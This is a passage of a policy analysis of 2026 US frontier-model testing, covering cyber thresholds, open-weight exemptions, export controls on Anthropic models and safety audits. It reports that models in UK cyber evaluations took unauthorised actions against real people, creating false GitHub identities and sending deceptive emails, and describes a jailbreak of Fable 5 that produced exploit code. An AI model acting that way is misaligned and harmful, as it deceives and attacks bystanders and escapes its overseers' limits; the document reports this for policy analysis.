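Tests also become outdated as models improve. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that fixed exercises no longer captured how the leading models behave in realistic settings. It also quoted a warning from Stanford University's annual AI Index that models were taking only months to master tests designed to stay difficult for years. In December, the British institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest network exercise, Zero Energy, which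 had taken five months to design, build and secure. The models solved it the first time the institute used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

Once a model completes the whole exercise, evaluators can't use it to measure how much further the model's abilities go, and the institute described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This hardly matters for a fixed threshold below the top of the scale, since a perfect score is above it. It is a much bigger problem for a "state of the art" rule, because two models with perfect scores look equal even if one is far ahead, and the agency has to build a harder test before it can say which one leads.

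The exercise also overstates the danger in two ways. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. A company with an alert security team would be harder to break into, and the model would be less likely to help an ordinary customer attack it. A score from such an exercise is good evidence of a model's ability under favourable conditions, but it isn't enough by itself to determine how much damage a release would do.

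### What secrecy gains and costs

Any good test needs some secrecy, which is why Scale AI keeps its chemistry questions private. A hacking benchmark may also draw on unpatched flaws or on methods that the NSA itself uses, which are further reasons to keep it secret. The threshold is sensitive too.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks and perhaps the exact score, but they don't obviously justify hiding everything else. The British institute keeps its simulated networks secret but still publishes how many steps they have, how many tokens each model got and how often it succeeded. The NSA could likewise describe the kinds of ability it tests, the effort it allows and the process for revising the threshold without revealing the exercises.

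Without that information, a developer can't show that the government has made a mistake, and mistakes are likely because scores vary so much with tools and budgets. If the NSA gave a model poorly adapted tools and concluded that it was below the threshold, outside experts would have no opportunity to notice the error. Reed observes in Semafor that nobody uses secret tests for new medicines or car safety, although he thinks the government has little to hide because the science of evaluating models is so young. If he is right about the science, that seems to me a reason for more outside criticism, since young methods need it most.

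Liu's Federation of American Scientists proposal would keep the tests classified but have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the government's evaluation standards. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. They could still catch a badly designed test, and the order currently provides for no reviewer.

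In June, Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Published findings might have given outsiders something to compare with the classified results. If the reports were accurate, the government was making less evidence public just as the secret assessments began.

### What a cyber test leaves out

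Because the order's threshold covers only hacking, a model that could help someone modify a dangerous virus might fall outside it. Biden's order, by contrast, set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. That threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one because such models are usually much smaller than those that write text.

The narrow scope makes some sense because the remedy the order offers is early access. A software company that gets a model early can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to its customers before attackers have the same tool. There is no equivalent in biology, because giving a hospital early access to a model that can help design a pathogen doesn't protect its patients, and a vaccine takes far longer than 30 days to develop. The useful responses to a biological danger are stronger safeguards, restricted access or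 a delay, and the order gives officials no power to require any of them.

According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, biological and chemical testing stays with the Commerce Department's centre, which oversees TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). This group draws on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, a better mix of expertise for such testing than the order's list of officials. But neither the announcement of the May agreements nor the order sets a level of biological ability at which the government would expect to see a model before release.

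A capability test also reveals little about what a model will do without instructions. Nolan reported that in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations at the British institute. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. It traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates the number of separate incidents.

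A benchmark that counts completed attacks would still rate these models as capable, without recording that they attacked the wrong targets. Two models with identical scores could differ greatly in how reliably they stay within their instructions, yet both would fall on the same side of the order's threshold.

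## Which open-weight models are exempt, and what reasons have been given?

A model with leading hacking abilities can still fall outside the August framework if its developer publishes the weights. Reporters learned this from people familiar with the White House briefing of 4 August 2026. They agreed that an exemption exists but described it differently, and some of the differences affect which developers benefit.

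### The reports of 4 to 6 August

Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that the guidelines exempt open models made by American companies, and named the chipmaker Nvidia as one such developer. Bloomberg focused on China, reporting that officials told leading American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face government testing (reprinted in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). In POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) wrote that the policy would not apply to "so-called open-source or open-weight models", without distinguishing by country. According to a summary by the company SmarterX, Reuters reported that the government would not safety-test open-weight systems, including Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron.

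The most natural reading of these accounts, despite their headlines, is that an open-weight model is exempt wherever its developer is based. Ramkumar also reported that the framework covers only closed American models, so a Chinese open-weight model would fall outside it both because it is open-weight and because it is not American. Bloomberg referred to a decision to spare open-weight models in general. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), published on 6 August, described the exemption broadly and said it included Chinese open models.

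The reports differ more over closed models from abroad, because the definition that sources gave Axios doesn't mention nationality. This hardly matters for Chinese companies, which are unlikely to hand over unreleased models anyway. A European developer with a strong closed model might be willing to do so, but it can't tell from these reports whether the framework would include it.

Axios's sources also described a second provision, under which nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released. This seems redundant if the definition already excludes open models. Officials may have wanted to reassure developers and the businesses that build on their models that nobody would later use the framework to demand changes. The provision would not stop Congress or a government department from restricting open models under other powers.

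The Journal, Bloomberg, POLITICO, Axios and CNN all relied on unnamed sources. Many of those sources had probably attended the same meeting or heard about it from someone who had, so the five reports are weaker evidence than five independent confirmations. Some later coverage adds no further evidence. For example, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), published in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, gives the same version as the Journal but says only that it is "reportedly" true. Still, competing reporters described the exemption within two days of each other, and none cited a source who disputed it. The exemption is very likely real, though its exact wording is unknown.

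The White House declined to comment to Axios on 4 August and did not respond to CNN on 6 August. It also did not respond to repeated requests from CBS News in September.

### An exemption "at least for now"

Several sources described the exemption as provisional. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal on 5 August that officials had told industry representatives they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. CNN's sources said open models would be outside the review "at least for now".

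Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese state news agency, was more specific, saying that open-weight models exempt at first might face review later if their capabilities made a breakthrough. Officials would then keep the exemption and make exceptions for unusually capable models, whereas the change Mitchell described would bring in the whole category by rewriting the definition. Developers would need to know what counts as a breakthrough, and Xinhua's summary gives no measure.

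In July, before the framework existed, an unnamed senior White House official hinted at further action. Responding to concerns about China and open-source AI, the official spoke of "plenty of ongoing work" beyond the June order, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*. Semafor also reported that American firms such as Reflection AI had pitched the administration a separate framework for open models, which set off rumours of another executive order.

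It would be hard for outsiders to notice if officials did change the exemption, because the government could keep an amended framework secret too.

### What officials have said about open models

None of the August reports quotes an official explaining why open models are exempt. Officials' more general remarks about open models and about regulation are the closest thing to stated reasons.

Most of the reasons given come from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office helped develop the framework. At a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas in early August, he said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role". He also wanted the framework to be "flexible" and to encourage companies and the government to share information. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" its adoption.

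The first remark fits the exemption well. If officials want more American open models, they have a reason not to add a step before release, even a voluntary one. The second is an argument against any regulation, and it applies just as much to OpenAI's closed models, which the framework covers. It helps explain why the testing is voluntary, but not why closed and open models are treated differently.

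Cairncross had made a similar point in July, when he told reporters that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". Semafor took this as a sign of support for open-source AI companies, but the remark is weak evidence about open-weight models because he may have been talking at least partly about the free software that much of the internet runs on. He had just said that the June order included "open-source scanning and deconfliction", and scanning usually means checking ordinary software for flaws.

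The administration had already expressed support for open models in its AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations for federal agencies published in July 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, the plan called open-source and open-weight models vital for innovation, academic research and secure adoption of AI in the public and private sectors. The plan also recommended that the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate frontier models from China for censorship and for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

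An exemption for open models is consistent with that policy. But the plan appeared in 2025, nine months before Anthropic's warning about Mythos, so the plan's support for open models doesn't show how officials would have weighed the danger of an open model that could break into defended networks.

CNN reported that White House officials have said they want both open and closed models to succeed. That goal is as compatible with testing both kinds as with exempting open models.

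### What reporters and analysts have inferred

Reporters and analysts have suggested more direct explanations, without an official confirming any of them.

One explanation is that open models are less capable than the leading closed ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that they did not yet match the top American models, while CNN reported that experts thought they were only months behind. If open models do trail, the government loses little by exempting them for now. But this doesn't explain why the exemption was written, because a model well behind the best wouldn't count as state of the art and the framework would leave it out anyway. The exemption matters only for an open-weight model that reaches the threshold, which is also when the government would have most reason to test it.

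A second explanation is that Chinese developers would not take part. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. He described the framework as a way for developers to cooperate before release. Another source said it works because companies want to stay on good terms with the American government, and added, "China doesn't care about that."

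This argument is convincing for Chinese companies. In July, the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly extracting data from American models. It would be odd to expect the company to give the government a month's access to its next model. But the reluctance of Chinese companies doesn't justify exempting Nvidia or Meta, which could cooperate easily, and a voluntary programme doesn't need an exemption for companies that won't volunteer.

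The government also has other ways to deal with Chinese models. Axios reported that the administration had considered several of them:

- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
- adding developers to the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- a government advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models

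Officials told CNN in August that no ban was in the works.

The third explanation concerns competition. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models after the recent attention to Chinese ones. American businesses already use Chinese models heavily, and *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) described a November congressional report on this dependence. In August, open-weight models received 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, and most of those models were Chinese. The figure covers only one service and excludes companies that run models on their own machines. Still, an official who wants American companies to win back these customers might understandably hesitate to ask the companies for a month of access before each release.

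Analysts disagree about whether the exemption helps with this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost, which is probably not what they want". Both could be right, since an exemption for all open models covers those from American developers and their Chinese competitors.

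Nvidia may also have influenced the exemption. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has campaigned for open models. According to Mitchell, he met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the last week of July. The framework, which the government later withheld, is dated the same week. Nvidia staff then took part in the White House meetings of 4 August, which covered open-source models. The timing suggests a link, but none of the reports says that Huang asked for the exemption or that officials added it after seeing him. The administration had also favoured open models in its Action Plan a year earlier, so it may not have needed persuading.

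Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, and Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for him.

### Cases the reports leave unsettled

The reported definition depends on whether a model is "closed-source", which is a poor term because, read strictly, it could also describe most open-weight models, whose training data is private. Officials probably didn't intend that reading, since the reports describe models like Llama and Nemotron as exempt. It is much less clear whether the exemption covers models whose developers give the weights only to approved researchers or to customers who sign a contract.

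OpenAI sells closed models and also offers open-weight ones. Ramkumar and Axios both described the testing as applying to models rather than companies, so OpenAI's best closed model could be covered while its open-weight models are exempt.

The exemption is harder to assess when an open model is derived from a closed one. Suppose a developer keeps a large model for internal use, trains a smaller model on its answers (a technique called distillation) and publishes the smaller model's weights. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's hacking ability, but it is exempt because it is open. The larger model is closed, but the order's 30-day period never applies because the developer never releases it to trusted partners. The government might therefore see neither model before the public can download the smaller one.

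Whether a closed model is exempt if its weights are published later depends on how officials classify it. Suppose a company launches a covered model as a paid service on 1 March and publishes its weights on 1 September. If officials classify a model once, at its first release, this one is closed, and they would seek access before it reaches partners or customers. If they classify each release separately, the March release is covered and the September release is exempt, even though the company can withdraw the service but not the weights. If they go by the company's long-term plan, the model might be exempt from the start.

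Under that last reading, a company could claim the exemption while selling a closed model for months, as long as it promised to publish the model later. Testing is voluntary, so the company could decline anyway, but claiming an exemption would sound better than refusing a government test.

Laboratories currently rarely publish the weights of a model they first released as closed. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the leading laboratories don't release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The think tank proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. If Congress adopted the proposal, publishing the weights of closed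 models later would become routine, and the government would need to decide whether a test of the closed version was enough.

Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks sell access to open-weight models that they run on their own servers. The weights are still public, so these models should be exempt. The company running the service may not have developed the model, and the June order gives only developers a way to offer early access.

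The answer could change if the service uses a version other than the published one. A developer might publish one set of weights and sell access to a stronger, further-trained set that it keeps private. The stronger version is closed by any ordinary definition, even if it has the same name as the published one. For a Chinese model on American servers, the executive order the administration once considered would have been more relevant than the framework, because it would have placed duties on the host.

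The framework may cover a proprietary model built on an exempt open-weight one. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own proprietary model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is exempt because it is Chinese and open-weight. Anysphere's model is American and proprietary, so the framework would presumably cover it if it had state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Anysphere could then offer the government a month with its model, although Moonshot had done most of the training and had already published the base model.

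If a company modified an open-weight model to make it better at hacking and published the result, the new version would also be open-weight. The reported exemption would apply to it even if the modification had raised the model from far below the threshold to well above it.

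## How voluntary is the testing in practice, and can the government carry it out?

The exemption's value to open-weight developers depends on what closed developers risk by refusing the test. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and officials can't use its testing section to create a licensing scheme. But lawyers at Ropes & Gray warned clients that companies that don't take part may face informal pressure or reputational damage, particularly once their competitors do. They added that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts and customers expect of a responsible company. A developer that skipped the test might have to explain why it had done less than its rivals if someone later used its model in a serious attack.

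In June 2026, officials emailed Meta to press it to submit its models for voluntary review, four people told the New York Times. According to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, Meta was then the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models. Meta replied that it hoped to sign one soon. This pressure was fairly mild compared with what two other companies faced that month.

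### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost it too, even if all their employees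 were American.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's. An unnamed official gave Axios a similar version, in which officials pressed the company to pause the release, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on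 Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day as the letter, mentions no such request. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

They also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, the Chinese open-weight developer. If that is right, attackers could get from other models whatever the suspension denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough that somebody with the Amazon report could check it. The government's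 public case consists mostly of Sacks's description.

The government had also helped to test Fable 5 in the weeks before the launch. According to Anthropic, American officials, the British institute, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This cooperation did not protect the company three days after the launch.

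### A licence requirement under another law

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign customers. The order's bar on licensing didn't apply because Lutnick used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such notices before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lawyers and reporters knew of no earlier case of it using export controls against a particular frontier model, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the move unprecedented.

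The legal argument depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably count as a deemed export, but a customer who only asks the model questions never sees the weights or the code.

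Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but his letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

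The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can distill it, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

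Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic and thought the government's authority plausible. He argued that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a hacking tool. But he wrote this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and the letter restricts the models without mentioning particular kinds of answer. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

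Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes his reason that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

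By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to suspend the model. But the only public account of the centre's opinion comes from Anthropic, whose product it was testing.

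Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. But the company had little reason to bargain hard while its newest products were switched off, so it is hard to call the whole package voluntary.

The case may reflect how the government treats Anthropic more than how it treats developers in general. The Pentagon had already tried to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with comparable hacking abilities the same way.

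Open-weight developers have some reason to worry about the precedent anyway. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, so the Commerce Department would have a stronger case against a company about to publish weights than it had against a chat service. Its power would be of little use once the weights were public, and Reddie says this is why open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing. The rules also exclude software that is already widely available. The August exemption doesn't change export law, so a developer exempt from testing could still receive a letter like Lutnick's the day before it releases a model.

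### OpenAI's short list of customers

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but withheld it from the public. The government had asked for a limited release at first, and the company gave the model's strongest version, Sol, to about 20 partners.

Accounts differ on how far the government was involved in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, while The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had approved each name. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's public comment supports the accounts of government approval. He wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the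 government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

Officials made a request, and none of these accounts mentions a legal power behind it. The August framework was still five weeks away. Under the order, developers and officials are meant to choose trusted partners together, but officials have no veto. OpenAI could have refused, but two weeks earlier the same administration had shut down its main competitor's best model, and Anthropic's customers still couldn't use Fable 5. Nobody has reported a threat, but officials may not have needed to make one in those circumstances.

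OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" that offered the best route to a wider release within weeks. It argued against making the arrangement permanent, saying it kept good tools from developers and the people who defend computer systems. Even a few weeks' delay hurts a company selling access to its newest model, arguably more than letting evaluators test the model while staff are still working on it.

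According to the court records on trusted partners, the earliest of the emails the government is withholding is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 announcement. That email may well concern the launch, though Lutnick was also approving a partner list for Mythos 5 at the time.

In September OpenAI itself decided to hold back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*. Because the government was not involved, the delay is not evidence of how the framework works.

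### What the public can learn about tests since August

The withheld emails run until 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners for at least one covered model more than six weeks after they finished the framework. The government has not named the models. In October Reuters described the Commerce Department's centre as having a role in the framework, partly answering a question the White House had left open in August.

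The British institute has published how GPT-6 Astra performed on its simulated networks. The American centre has largely stopped issuing such reports, so the public depends on developers to disclose whether the centre tested GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A developer can say that the government tested a model without disclosing how long the evaluators had, whether they could switch off the safeguards or what they asked the company to change.

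In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources. White House officials also had the centre take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

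Some of the centre's work has still become public. Its website mentions an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out after the reported instruction, and Scale AI published the chemistry test it had developed with the centre in October. Officials may worry less about publishing a general test or results for a rival country's model than about revealing what an unreleased American model can do.

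### A budget of $10 million

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. If it spent all of that on staff, at a full cost of $250,000 each, it could employ 40 people and would have nothing left for computers. Those 40 would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and foreign models, and the centre would have to compete for recruits with companies that pay far more.

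The shortage matters less for the order than for the rest of the government's testing, because the NSA is a much larger agency and makes the final decision on hacking abilities. Biological and chemical tests depend more on the centre. Companies could help with the cost by providing computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do, but the evaluators would then rely on the companies they evaluate.

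Testing methods are a problem as well as money. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself. Older tests check only the result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. To catch such mistakes, an evaluator has to examine every step, which takes longer than checking the result.

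The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House asked the new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has since also served as acting director.

The Journal's sources described the halt to publication as part of a contest over who evaluates models. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had told a new group to do what the centre was already doing. OpenAI spoke to the administration in the centre's favour and later urged policymakers to give it more money. OpenAI had worked with the centre since 2024 and had reason to prefer it to a security agency whose criteria the company couldn't discuss in public.

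The Associated Press found that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, although Senator Budd had already raised the matter in his June letter. In November, the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

### Reporting to the White House

By November, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to ABC News anonymously to protect current employees. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Both accounts may describe the same change. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

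A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to manage the centre with him six months earlier, which would be around April. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he told it to stop publishing, and the White House's influence began earlier than the November report suggests.

Critics fear that the president's staff could politicise decisions about hacking or biological weapons, or soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Over the summer, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company while also needing its cooperation on testing. An administration in that position would control the evaluators judging Anthropic's models, and could have reasons either to exaggerate a danger or to hide one.

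Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. They have some grounds for this. The order does not assign the centre a role by name, a national security memo in June left it out, and its work had little effect on the Fable 5 suspension until after it had happened. A small office inside the Commerce Department might struggle to get a meeting with the president's advisers. Evaluators who could warn those advisers the same day might prevent a bad release.

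Both effects could occur together. Without published reports, the public could not tell whether officials had respected the evaluators' conclusions or rewritten them.

### Auditors and the September accord

At the White House on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

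On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and set dates, which Reuters reported from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

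The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) and to ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The second requirement fits the summer's incidents, in which models attacked real organisations during tests.

A government evaluator wants to know how well a model can hack when asked, while an auditor working on this would be more concerned with whether the company notices and stops a model that hacks without permission. A model could behave perfectly inside the company, satisfy the auditor and still be very useful to a criminal who got past its safeguards. The auditor is also unlikely to have the NSA's secret knowledge of hacking.

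The company chooses and pays the auditor. The Associated Press noted that leading developers can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. Government evaluators are more independent because they don't need the developer's fees and it can't replace them with a friendlier team, but they still need its permission to see an unreleased model. Public companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and regulators can punish auditors who do them badly. The White House statement includes no comparable penalty for a missed deadline or a weak audit.

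Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing has left if the largest companies run their own evaluations and hire outsiders to check them. One reason it still has a role is that an audit of controls doesn't measure dangerous abilities. Someone still has to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and a government has better access than an accounting firm to people with the relevant expertise.

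The milestones do not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. They apply to companies, and two of these, Meta and Nvidia, have published well-known open-weight models. Read plainly, the milestones would require Nvidia to hire an auditor to monitor the safety of models that the August framework exempts from government testing. Such monitoring would make sense before publication, when only Nvidia holds the weights and harmful behavior by a model could do damage from Nvidia's computers. Once other people have downloaded the model, neither the auditor nor Nvidia can see what they do with it.

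Only the six signatories have made these commitments. Reflection AI, the American start-up that had asked for a separate framework for open models, did not sign, and neither did Moonshot. Either company could publish a model with leading hacking abilities without a government test under the framework or an auditor under the accord.

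## How does publishing a model's weights change what a test must show?

If the government tested a model whose weights Moonshot or Reflection AI was about to publish, it couldn't just repeat the test it gives Anthropic or OpenAI. Once the weights are published, people can run their own copies, and the developer no longer has the control it would keep over a closed model after release.

| What the developer wants to do | Closed model | Open-weight model on someone else's machines |
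|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Scan requests and answers | Not possible |
| Stop one user | Suspend the account | Not possible |
| Block a kind of request | Add or tighten a filter | Supply a filter, which the user can switch off |
| Repair a fault | Change the model for everyone | Publish a new version, which users can ignore |
| Control further training | Refuse it, or offer it as a service and check the data | Not possible |
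| Withdraw the model | Close the service | Remove its own download page; existing copies still work |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were soon downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a correction but could not have made anyone install it.

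### Where the contrast is weaker

Closed models can also be misused. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, which can weaken its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access. This slightly overstates the provider's ability to detect attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users disguised harmful training data well enough to pass the provider's checks. The provider can still close the account once it finds out.

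A closed model's weights can also leak. A thief could then do anything that a user of an open-weight model can do, without the developer's filters or account rules. Evaluators therefore have some reason to measure what any very capable model can do without safeguards, however its developer plans to release it.

Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. The Commerce Department's centre tested GLM-5.2 on rented servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which cost far more than an ordinary computer. Most users go through a hosting company instead, which can filter requests and close accounts much as OpenAI can. But a customer turned away by one host can try another, or rent servers like the centre's. The expense probably stops casual misuse but does much less to stop an organised criminal group.

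### What evaluators have to measure

Evaluators can test a closed model and its safeguards as one product. If they find that a determined user can get help with an attack, the developer can strengthen a filter and ask them to try again, before or after release. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June, when it trained a new filter and the centre compared it with the old one.

Users can change an open-weight model, so there is no fixed product to test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to consider the whole range of versions that others might make from the weights. It says that testing before release must include the most dangerous version that evaluators can produce by further training. A bad result after release would come too late for the developer to withhold the model.

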